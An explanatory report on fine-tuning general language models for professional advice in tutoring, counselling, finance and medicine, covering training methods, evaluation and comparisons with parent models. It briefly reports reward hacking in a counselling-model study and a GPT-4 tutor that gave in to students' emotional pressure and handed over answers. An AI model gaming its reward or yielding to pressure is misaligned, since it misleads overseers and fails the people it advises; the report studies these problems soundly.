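# Fine-tuning general language models for professional advice: effects on accuracy, confidence and general ability

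## What domain fine-tuning is and what is measured

Domain fine-tuning means further training a general-purpose language model on material from a single field, such as medicine, psychology or education. Developers use it to build systems that advise people, such as a chatbot for patients' questions, a study adviser for undergraduates or an assistant for counsellors. In this report, the parent model is the general model before this training, and the tuned model is the result. Providers usually call the parent the "base model" in their documentation.

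Researchers and developers disagree about how domain fine-tuning affects the advice a model gives. Some think it makes models better advisers. Others think a strong general model with good instructions does as well without it, and still others think it improves the manner of the advice but makes it less accurate. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what fine-tuning does to a model and what studies of advice can measure.

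### How developers make a general model

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of one) in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but, as Anthropic's *Glossary* explains, is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers then fine-tune it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on human rankings of its answers. The model that a hospital or university starts from has therefore usually been fine-tuned once already.

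The most direct way to adapt a general language model to a field is continued pretraining, which is more next-word training on raw specialist text such as journals and textbooks. Because this text does not resemble a consultation, developers commonly follow continued pretraining with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers to example questions.

### One training example, step by step

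Suppose a university wants a model that advises students, so it collects exchanges between students and experienced tutors. In one, a student writes that she failed her statistics midterm and asks whether to drop the course. The tutor's reply begins, "When is the drop deadline?"

The training program gives the student's message to the model, which assigns a probability to every token that might open the reply. In this invented case, the parent model gives 45% to "I'm", as in "I'm sorry to hear that", and only 2% to "When", the first token of the tutor's reply. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss on "When" is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. A token predicted with certainty would have a loss of zero. The program then adds "When" to the text, regardless of which token the model ranked highest, and moves on to the next token.

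| Tutor's token | Probability from the parent model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| When | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| is | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| the | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| drop | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| deadline | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| ? | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss for the whole answer is the average over its T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the student's message and yₜ is the tutor's token at position t. For these six tokens, L is about 1.22, and more than half of the total comes from the first word. The loss usually excludes the student's words, which serve only as context.

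Next the program computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The learning rate η is a small number that the developer sets. At the model's output, the upward push on the tutor's token equals one minus its probability, and the downward push on every other token equals that token's own probability. So "When" gets an upward push of 0.98, "I'm" gets a downward push of 0.45, and "deadline", to which the parent model already gave a high probability, gets an upward push of only 0.20. This example therefore mostly trains the model to open with a question where the parent would have opened with sympathy.

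A single step changes the model very little, so the program works through the whole collection, often several times. Meanwhile, the developer tracks the loss on examples held back from training. If that loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is memorising its examples. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes copies of the model saved at the end of each pass, so that a developer can return to one saved before the memorising began.

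The calculation that changes the weights doesn't depend on whether the tutor's answer is true. If the tutor had given a wrong date for the deadline, the weights would have moved towards the wrong date in the same way. All the model's answers depend on the same weights, so a step taken for this student can also alter replies on unrelated subjects. This is how forgetting, the loss of abilities that the parent model had, becomes possible.

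The providers' own examples and advice mostly concern how a model answers. The sample data in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* train a chatbot to give sarcastic answers about the largest planet and the author of the *Odyssey*, facts that any recent parent model can already supply. Google Cloud recommends SFT for strict output formats, classification, and the style or tone of a field. But in its guidance for Gemini 2 models, Google Cloud also called SFT particularly effective where a field's language or content differs significantly from the original training data. That is a larger claim, and whether it is true is one of the main points in dispute.

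Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. Microsoft also suggests starting with 50 but says hundreds or thousands are better. Developers can use example answers from a larger model instead of human experts and train a smaller model to reproduce them, which is called distillation. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends distillation for medical and scientific questions that need step-by-step reasoning, and says to expect smaller gains where the smaller model already performs nearly as well as the larger one.

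### Training fewer weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft uses for the fine-tuning it sells, takes less. LoRA freezes the parent's weights and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, that it adds alongside a large weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + BA, usually with a fixed scaling factor on BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 numbers together, or 0.4% as many.

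B starts at zero, so the tuned model is identical to its parent before training. Developers can restore the parent later by removing the added matrices. LoRA reduces the number of weights trained, and developers can combine it with any of the training methods described here. According to Google Cloud, full fine-tuning may produce higher quality on highly complex tasks, but it costs more in both training and use.

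### Training on expert preferences and on scores

SFT needs answers good enough to copy, but for much advice it is easier for an expert to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. Preference training uses these choices. Each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred, and the model learns to make the preferred response more probable and the other less so, as Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically train a separate model to predict the human choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly.

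Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model. For each answer it takes the change in log-probability since training began, Δ = ln p(now) − ln p(at the start), and sets the loss at

−ln σ(β × (Δ preferred − Δ rejected))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β governs how tightly the training holds the model to its starting point. Before the first step both changes are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. The experts who do the choosing thus set the direction of travel, including any taste they have for warmth, length or a confident tone.

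Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the pair with a score. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. On Google's platform, scores range from −1 to 1, and a developer can combine up to 16 graders, including exact matching against a reference answer and an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades in place of a human expert. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) announced a similar choice between rule-based graders and AI judges. Exact matching works for a drug dose, but there is no reference answer for the student with the failed midterm, so the developer would need some kind of judge, and the tuned model would come to reflect whatever that judge rewards.

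### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can also put the field's knowledge and habits into the prompt. The prompt might instruct the model to ask about deadlines before recommending anything, and include two or three exchanges from good tutors. Google Cloud advises developers to find the best prompt first and fine-tune only if errors persist.

When a user asks a question, retrieval searches a collection of documents, here perhaps the university's calendar and withdrawal rules, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. This suits facts that change every term, because the university can correct a document in a minute but would have to retrain a model. The answer is limited by what the search finds and, as Anthropic points out, by the quality of the collection.

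### How advice differs from an exam question

A statistics exam question includes everything needed to answer it, and examiners agree on the answer. The student's question leaves out the deadline, the weight of the final exam, and whether her scholarship depends on a full course load, all of which a good adviser would find out. Even with all the facts, two experienced tutors might recommend different things. An accurate answer can also be bad advice, for instance if it explains the withdrawal rules to someone who wrote that she has not slept for a week and sees no way forward. The reply to her should be gentle, attend to her safety and refer her to a counsellor. Google Cloud considers SFT a good option when the output is not complex and is relatively easy to define, which is seldom true of professional advice.

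Studies of tuned advisers therefore measure several different things:

- Factual accuracy is the share of a model's checkable answers that are correct, usually on questions with a known key.
- Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.
- General ability is performance outside the training field, for example in following instructions, in general knowledge or in other languages.
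- Expert judgement is the opinion that qualified practitioners form when they read the answers.

These four measures can change independently. Training on the tutor's replies might please every tutor on a panel without changing the model's exam score. None of the four measures the outcome for the client, since the panel judges the reply without learning whether the student passed.

Training software also reports token accuracy, which is easy to misread. It is the share of tokens in the example answers that the model predicted correctly. In Microsoft's illustration, five correct out of six gives 0.83. A model that opened with "What is the last day to drop?" would get the first token of the tutor's answer wrong, although the advice is the same.

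### Why the parent model is the proper comparison

Measuring the effect of domain fine-tuning requires comparing the tuned model with the model it came from and holding everything else equal. A tuned model may beat or lose to another company's model for reasons unrelated to the tuning, so that comparison can help a buyer choose a product but cannot isolate the effect of the training. If a developer tunes a raw pretrained model and uses that raw model as the baseline, the gain includes the ordinary ability to answer questions, which any general assistant has.

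Prompts are the most common source of unfairness in comparisons between a tuned model and its parent. Microsoft advises developers to include their best instructions in every training example, and warns that the tuned model may do worse if the system message (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) differs from the one used in training. The tuned model is therefore usually tested with a prompt that suits it. If the parent gets only the question, any improvement that came from the instructions is wrongly attributed to the training. The parent should get a prompt written with the same effort, and any retrieved documents that the tuned model gets. The test questions should not have been used in training or in writing the prompts.

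Comparing a tuned model with its parent is also harder when the models reason at length before they answer. SFT on Gemini models leaves the reasoning out of the training, and Google's guidance for the Gemini 2 generation suggested running tuned models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A parent model tested under the same restriction may perform well below its best, so a fair study would also report the parent's results with reasoning on.

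### Which models outsiders can tune in late 2026

Outside researchers can prompt the strongest models of late 2026 but mostly cannot train them. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and no customer will be able to start a job there from 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed the models open to SFT in June 2026 as GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, all from April 2025. Outsiders can work with the GPT-6 models only through prompts and retrieval. Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 available to approved customers in May 2026, but that model dates from August 2025, and OpenAI will retire it from its own service on 11 December 2026.

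Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its Claude interface, though it invites interested customers to ask. For a time, customers could fine-tune Claude through Amazon's cloud. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. But that model had entered AWS's "Legacy" state in March 2026, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* bars new fine-tuning jobs on models in that state. In September, Claude 3 Haiku went out of service in the only region where customers could tune it.

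Google is the most open of the three. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, SFT became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two lighter models on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. The notes also announce the Gemini 4 models, Google's frontier line, but don't mention any form of tuning for them.

Anyone with the hardware can still fine-tune open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Cloud companies also tune some of them as a service. Google offered tuning for Gemma 4 models of up to 31 billion parameters in mid-2026, and Amazon added Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in February. The withdrawal of a service matters less for these models, because a researcher with a copy of the weights can continue tuning elsewhere. For example, Amazon ended new tuning jobs for Llama 3.1 8B on its service when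 it moved the model to its "Legacy" state in September 2026.

The evidence on professional advice has the same limits. Much of it comes from open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and from GPT-4o. OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and every tuned version of it on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to rerun those experiments on OpenAI's service. Outsiders can test how well carefully prompted GPT-6 and Claude models advise, but they have no tuned versions to compare them with.

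## The view that specialist training makes better advisers

Supporters of domain fine-tuning argue that general assistants have enough knowledge to advise but are trained to respond in the wrong way. According to *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025), the people who write and rank the training answers for these assistants are told to favour complete answers in as few turns as possible. That suits someone who wants an email rewritten, but a tutor often has to hold back the answer so that the student tries first, and a counsellor has to understand a client's trouble before suggesting a remedy. On this view, training on examples of professional practice teaches a model how to advise as well as the facts of the profession.

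*CoDAE* (Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the complaint. The paper examined conversations between students and a GPT-4 homework tutor. The tutor tended to give the answer as soon as a student asked for it. It also repeated itself when a student was unsure and gave in to emotional threats. In many conversations, a student repeatedly typed some version of "I don't know", and each time the tutor supplied the next step.

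### Why supporters distrust prompts

In early 2024, Polygence, the tutoring company that Perczel and Chow run, began trying to change how a model behaves by giving it instructions. Its staff built a research mentor on GPT-4, divided a student's project into five stages and wrote a prompt for each. The prompts grew to between 500 and 1,000 words as the staff added rules for new situations, and GPT-4 could not follow them all. Smaller stages with prompts of 200 to 300 words worked better, but the mentor still wrote long blocks of text and placed its questions badly. The company then tried newer models, including o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and used retrieval to supply good examples. By early 2025 it had concluded that prompts could not produce a tutor as good as a human.

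Perczel and colleagues think no finite list of rules can cover the ways a good tutor adapts to different students, subjects and goals. A model can learn from a tutor's transcripts when to stop hinting, even if she can't state the rule she follows. They also suspect that a prompt has less effect as a conversation gets longer, because it makes up a shrinking share of the text the model is working from. They began to suspect this while trying the educational modes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered in 2025, whose replies seemed to get wordier as the conversation went on.

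This is one company's account of a product that disappointed it, and newer models follow long instructions much better than GPT-4 did. In a more controlled test, Yuan and colleagues gave the same prompt to tuned and untuned versions of four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt was to guide students without giving away answers. According to an LLM judge, the tuned versions still gave away fewer answers and offered better guidance. So for models of this size, training improved on what the prompt alone achieved.

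The same experiment also counts against the general claim about prompts. The original tutoring conversations were too poor to train on, so Yuan and colleagues had a larger general model, Qwen2.5 72B, rewrite the tutor's replies. That model had no special training in tutoring, but a detailed prompt and some examples were enough for it to produce the behaviour that the smaller models then learned.

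### Training on real tutoring

TeachLM avoids this difficulty because its examples come from people. Polygence had more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions in which tutors guided students through projects lasting four to six months. Most of the tutors held or were working towards advanced degrees. Perczel and colleagues first used the sessions to measure how much general models differ from human tutors.

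| Measure | Human tutors | Most general models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that contains a question | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Known facts about the student that the tutor uncovers | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding skill before a coding project | almost always | 50–80% |

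They then tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on the tutors' side of the transcripts. Both models moved closer to the human tutors on the six measures. Overall, tuning doubled the student's share of the conversation and increased the number of turns by half. The models' conversational habits changed early in training. The models took much longer to learn to find out about the student, and after tuning they still missed a good deal of what the human tutors had uncovered.

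The students in these tests were simulated. A general model prompted to play a student was a poor substitute because it produced 22% of the words in its conversations with GPT-4, whereas real students had produced 10.5%. The researchers therefore tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash on the students' side of the transcripts. They chose ten students for it to imitate and ran ten conversations between each simulated student and each version of the tutor. Software counted several of the measures, and an LLM judged the more complex ones. Polygence staff who posed as students also found the tuned tutor less wordy and more curious about them.

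Comparing the tutor with its parent models is right, but its training data, the simulated students and the human targets all came from Polygence's sessions, so the results show how well a model can learn that company's style of tutoring. There is some reason to value that style, because more student talk was associated with greater academic confidence and satisfaction in an earlier randomised trial on the platform.

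Perczel and colleagues concede that any model could score well on the six measures if its prompt included simple rules, such as always asking about coding experience. They regard the measures as signs of good teaching and warn against treating them as targets. But they did not report how the parent models scored with such rules, so the experiment does not show whether training was necessary. They also did not test factual accuracy or general ability. If the student who failed her midterm asked whether to drop the course, a tutor that replied with one short question about her goals would do well on several of these measures, even if it then gave her the wrong deadline.

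Google's LearnLM project began with a similar plan, according to Perczel and colleagues. The team hired people to pose as students but found the resulting conversations too noisy to train on. It then fine-tuned a model on synthetic conversations that education experts had helped design. The tuned model improved on several educational benchmarks, including those for guiding students to answers and identifying misconceptions. In Polygence's tests, LearnLM also kept conversations going longer than any other off-the-shelf model. The summary in *TeachLM* gives results only for teaching behaviour, not for factual accuracy or general ability.

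The LearnLM team later switched to training Gemini to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer puts in the prompt. The team said that defining ideal tutoring was "prohibitively difficult" and that tuned models were costly to maintain when the base models were improving so fast. The new approach is still specialist training, but its purpose is to make prompts work better, which gives considerable support to the people who prefer prompts.

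### Counselling models that learn from other models

Researchers can't access most real counselling sessions because of client privacy, so they usually train counselling models on text that other models wrote. *Beyond Empathy* (Hu, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, PsyLLM. The researchers began with 8,752 Reddit posts about mental health and added client messages from two existing counselling datasets. For each post, a DeepSeek model assessed the writer's emotions, planned a conversation of up to three rounds and wrote the client's side. A second DeepSeek model played the counsellor, with a prompt to reason from diagnostic manuals and schools of therapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, before it replied. After filtering, the researchers had 18,852 conversations for training and 450 for testing. They used SFT to train Qwen3-8B to write the clinical reasoning before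 the reply.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether prompting could match SFT. In one version, untuned Qwen3-8B received a few example conversations from the dataset. In another, it wrote its reasoning in one step and its reply in the next. PsyLLM scored higher than both on all the criteria, and Hu and colleagues conclude that SFT is essential for this kind of reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because a prompted general model wrote all the clinical reasoning in the training data, so prompting evidently works on some models. The experiment shows that a few examples were not enough for an 8-billion-parameter model and that SFT could teach it to do what a larger model did when instructed.

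For the main comparison, five psychology experts with clinical training rated 100 turns from each model without knowing which model had written them. They scored empathy and insight, support for the client's autonomy, attunement, and safety. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, PsyLLM received 0.649, GPT-4o 0.578 and DeepSeek-V3 0.534. Gemini 2.0 Flash, used as an LLM judge, ranked the three in the same order.

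The experts also rated four earlier models that other teams had tuned for counselling. These scored between 0.218 and 0.404, well below both general models, so specialist training did not make up for their other weaknesses. PsyLLM's lead over GPT-4o may come as much from a newer base model and better training data as from specialisation itself. The ratings can't separate these causes, because the experts did not rate PsyLLM's base model, Qwen3-8B, without tuning.

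PsyLLM also had an advantage because the test conversations came from the same process as its training conversations. When the researchers varied the amount of training data, the score rose from 0.719 with a fifth of the dataset to 0.739 with four fifths, then fell to 0.662 with all of it. They suggest that the quality of the added examples may explain the drop.

None of PsyLLM's scores measures factual accuracy or general ability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess whether the model recognises a crisis, diagnoses correctly, recommends safe treatment or refers people to professional care. No clients took part in the evaluation, whereas Therabot, another mental health chatbot, has been tested in a randomised trial.

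Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, used preferences between answers instead of example answers to copy. They collected 26,483 client messages and had four models, drawn from a pool of 20, answer each one as a therapist. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including empathy, clarity and respect for the client's autonomy. Two answers to the same message could form a preference pair if their average scores differed by at least one point. The resulting dataset, PsyCoPref, contains about 36,000 pairs. Two hired therapists checked 200 of them and on average agreed with GPT-4o's choice 88.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. These choices were fairly easy, however, because the researchers had already discarded pairs with similar scores.

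The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. The first was ordinary DPO on the fixed set of pairs. In the second, the model wrote eight answers to each client message, and a separate grader the researchers had trained on PsyCoPref picked the best and the worst. DPO used those two as a new pair, and the process repeated with the updated model. The table gives the percentage of test messages on which GPT-4o chose each model's answer over its own.

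| Llama 3.1 8B | No length limit | Length similar to GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned parent | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated DPO on its own answers | 87.0% | 77.0% |

The gain over the parent model is very large. The right-hand column shows how much of the apparent lead over GPT-4o depended on answer length. When answers were similar in length, the model trained on fixed pairs only matched GPT-4o.

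GPT-4o labelled the training pairs, competed against the tuned model, and judged the contest. A model that has learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly should do well when GPT-4o is the judge, so the therapists' verdicts are more informative than the 87% figure. The therapists compared 200 pairs of answers in shuffled order and clearly preferred the tuned model overall, with and without the length limit. Their choices matched GPT-4o's in 82.5% of cases.

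Zhang and colleagues were worried about reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. When they trained the model on fixed pairs, its win rate against GPT-4o rose and then fell, a pattern that researchers associate with reward hacking. The win rate was steadier when they trained the model on its own answers. They list reward hacking as a problem for future work and say that a therapist should review the model's answers before any client sees them.

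The seven principles don't include factual or clinical correctness. In one of the paper's examples, a client describes months of fear that relatives will kill her and strangers are poisoning her food. The tuned model's winning answer contains a long acknowledgement of her distress, questions about her other symptoms and techniques to reduce anxiety. GPT-4o's losing answer is vaguer. Neither answer includes advice to see a doctor, although she says she suspects something more than anxiety. The researchers attribute the tuned model's win to its warmth and detail.

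Zhang and colleagues tested general ability only in their graders. An 8-billion-parameter grader trained on 10,000 counselling pairs picked the better answer 74.5% of the time on a general benchmark, compared with 88.8% for one trained on 10,000 general pairs and 89.6% for one trained on a half-and-half mixture. They did not report whether the counselling model had become worse at other tasks.

### Accuracy on finance exams

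The clearest early evidence of a gain in accuracy comes from finance, where exam questions have an answer key. In *How Much Does ChatGPT Know about Finance?*, Fairhurst and Greene (2025) analysed more than 10,000 responses from several models to questions from American securities licensing exams. Without tuning, GPT-3.5 scored just over 63% and GPT-4 scored 84.5%, according to a column by the finance professor Gertjan Verdickt. The researchers then tuned GPT-3.5 on examples of correct answers with explanations. According to Washington State University's *ChatGPT errors show it cannot replace finance professionals, yet*, the tuned model was nearly as accurate as GPT-4, and its explanations were more like those of human professionals than GPT-4's were.

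Fine-tuning closed most of a gap of about 20 points between a model and its successor, GPT-4, which had reached its level without any finance training. Both models have since been superseded. Verdickt reports that accuracy still depended on how a question was worded and on settings such as the randomness of the output. Even after tuning, the model did worse on specialised questions about clients' insurance coverage and tax status, which are closer to personal advice than questions about how markets work. Accounts of the study mention no test of ability outside finance.

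Other finance models of that period did less well. *Financial Knowledge Large Language Model* (2024) reports that models given further training on financial text did not make the expected gains on two professional finance exams, with questions in Chinese and English. One of them, Tongyi-Finance-14B, scored lower than the general Qwen-14B on three of four measures. The kind of data may explain the difference, since GPT-3.5 was trained on worked answers and these models on financial text.

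### Comparison with models from 2026

Most of the general models in these studies are now old. A counselling model beat GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, but that is weak evidence that it would beat a model someone might choose today. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a more current comparison in *TACT*. They tuned Qwen3.5-4B to teach English as a second language and tested it against models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both have since been superseded, but they are much closer to current models than GPT-4o is.

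The training data came from 260 real lessons that two teachers gave to 13 learners by text chat. The researchers labelled the teachers' replies with 13 strategies, such as giving a hint, flagging an error or confirming a correct answer. They trained the model briefly on the teachers' replies with SFT, then used reinforcement fine-tuning. The model wrote eight replies at each point in a lesson, and an LLM judge scored them for choice of teaching move, respect for the learner's agency, accuracy, tone and conciseness. The judge could see the real teacher's reply and its strategy label. A reply that gave away the answer or helped too much lost a full point, which equals the gap between the lowest and highest possible average of the five scores.

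The test used 78 moments from the same collection of lessons, and the same DeepSeek model served as judge. The table gives each score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Overall | Teaching move | Accuracy | Learner's agency | Conciseness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 83.2 | 69.2 | 91.7 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| Untuned parent | 62.9 | 51.6 | 79.8 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 75.6 |
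| qwen3.7-max | 82.9 | 74.4 | 96.2 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.7 | 75.6 | 94.9 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 93.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6 | 73.4 | 93.3 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 97.4 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 84.3 |

The tuned model improved on its parent in every column, including the accuracy of its English teaching. It also came first overall, ahead of far larger models, but its lead over qwen3.7-max is much too small to be meaningful with 78 test items.

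The individual scores only partly support the case for specialist training. Supporters complain that general models hand over solutions, and GPT-5.5 did give away answers or help too much in 26.9% of cases, against 2.6% for the tuned model. But the general models in the table were more accurate than the tuned model and better at choosing the teaching move, the measure closest to professional method. The tuned model's overall lead also depends heavily on its short replies. Without the conciseness score, qwen3.7-max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 all have higher averages.

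The version trained with SFT alone scored 66.3 overall against the parent's 62.9, a difference well within the margin of error. That SFT covered only about 6% of the examples, so the result doesn't show that copying teachers is useless, but it does mean that nearly all the improvement came from practice against the judge's scores. The same judge then marked the test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and advise readers to look at other evidence as well.

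Part of that evidence comes from 50 learners, who each held four short conversations with unnamed tutors and rated them out of 7. The tuned model averaged 5.54, and the model it was tuned from averaged 5.15. Two large general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, averaged 5.47 and 5.45, so learners rated them about the same as the small specialist. This part of the study did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, or measure how much English anyone learned.

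Yang and colleagues also ran the tuned model on four outside benchmarks and found no loss compared with the parent model. On one for mathematics tutoring, the score rose from 0.743 to 0.880. All four benchmarks concern tutoring, so they show that the training carried over to other kinds of teaching, but not whether the model lost ability outside teaching.

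## The view that strong general models do not need it

The large general models that Yang and colleagues tested had no special training as English tutors, yet all of them scored higher for accuracy than the small tuned model. People who think strong models don't need specialist training would expect this, because in their view a large general model has been trained on most of the public literature of medicine, psychology and education, including the journals and textbooks that a developer would use for continued pretraining. They add that general models improve so quickly that a new one soon overtakes the latest specialist model. A developer can move prompts and retrieval to the new model but has to repeat any fine-tuning.

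### Medical exams from GPT-4 to o1-preview

Specialist training helped the first generation of language models, which were small. Models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, trained on biomedical papers, did well on biomedical tasks. Google applied the same idea on a much larger scale with Med-PaLM 2, a version of its general model PaLM 2 tuned to answer medical questions. In 2023, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, with five worked examples in its prompt, scored 81.4%.

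Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to close that gap with a better prompt. Their method, Medprompt, starts with a collection of practice questions with known answers. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each practice question, and the program discards the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. For each test question, the program finds the five remaining practice questions closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program selects the most frequent answer.

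With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA. Having the model write out its reasoning added the most, about 3.4 points, while choosing similar examples and voting over repeated answers added about 2.2 points each. GPT-4 also scored higher with reasoning it had written itself (86.9%) than with reasoning clinicians wrote for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%). Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine, and it raised GPT-4's scores by a similar amount on exams in other fields, including law, accounting, nursing and psychology.

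This result is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it appears. Med-PaLM 2 was fine-tuned from PaLM 2, not GPT-4, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of medical training from the difference between PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Medprompt also needs many medical practice questions, which a developer could use for SFT. Nori and colleagues themselves thought that fine-tuning and prompting might work well together.

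A year later, the prompt mattered much less. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Given only the question and a simple instruction, o1-preview scored higher on MedQA than GPT-4 with Medprompt. It also scored higher than Med-Gemini, Google's newer specialist model, which could search the web.

| Model | Medical fine-tuning | Method | MedQA score |
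|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | Five examples | 81.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Yes | Best of several prompting methods | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 | No | Medprompt | 90.2% |
| Med-Gemini | Yes | Web search | 91.1% |
| o1-preview | No | Simple prompt | 96.0% |

Public exam questions may have been in the models' pretraining data, so the researchers used 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, held after o1-preview's training data ended. The model scored 98.2% in Japanese, so memorised questions cannot explain its performance.

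The same experiments count against the claim that prompts carry over to the next model. Worked examples had helped GPT-4, but putting five of them in o1-preview's prompt lowered its MedQA score. A more detailed task description helped slightly, and voting over several answers still helped on every benchmark. A developer moving Medprompt to o1-preview would therefore have had to retest it and remove part of it, though that is far less work than repeating a fine-tune.

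The table shows that general models overtook specialist ones twice in about a year. This leaves open whether medical training had stopped working, because nobody outside OpenAI could train o1-preview on medical data and compare the result with the original. Answering that question requires comparing pairs of models that differ only in their specialist training.

### Medical models against their own parents

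*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for seven medical language models. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), covered ten and added questions about clinical notes. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were built on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. Most developers had continued pretraining on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and some had added medical questions or conversations.

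Language models are sensitive to trivial features of a prompt, such as the punctuation after the word "Question", so the researchers chose a prompt separately for each model on each dataset. They generated ten formats at random, added one they had designed by hand, and combined each with ten sets of three worked examples, which gave 110 prompts. They then tested each model with the prompt that had produced its best score on a separate set of validation questions. Where a medical model's developers had recommended a format, the researchers kept it and varied only the examples.

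They also checked whether each difference could be due to chance. They scored each test question +1 if only the medical model answered it correctly, −1 if only the parent did, and 0 otherwise, so the average score was the difference in accuracy. They then drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from the test questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the average for each. If the middle 95% of these averages included zero, they counted the two models as tied.

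The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the medical model won, tied or lost, where each comparison is one pair of models on one dataset.

| Questions | Worked examples in the prompt | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam-style | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
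| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The last row covers ten models on three datasets, which makes 30 comparisons. The medical models won 8, tied 5 and lost 17. In one dataset, the models have to judge whether a statement follows from a passage in a patient's notes. In the other two, they have to work out what an abbreviation in a note stands for. The researchers left out datasets with longer notes here because the notes and the worked examples together would not fit in most of the models' prompts.

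A tie doesn't prove that two models are equally good, because some of the exam datasets have only 100 to 300 questions, too few to detect a gain of two or three points. The losses are harder to dismiss, but some reflect trouble with answering in the required form. Without worked examples, BioMedGPT-LM-7B scored lower than its parent on every dataset of clinical notes, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When the software restricted it to an answer letter, it scored higher than its parent on half of them. Medical training seems to have damaged this model's ability to follow instructions more than its medical knowledge, although its developers had also published few details of how to prompt it.

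#### Why earlier papers found gains

The developers of these medical models had usually reported improvements. Jeong and colleagues also found apparent improvements when they relaxed their own rules, giving each general model the prompt that worked best for its medical version and counting any difference in score as a win or a loss. The medical models' share of wins then rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on exam-style questions without worked examples, and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes.

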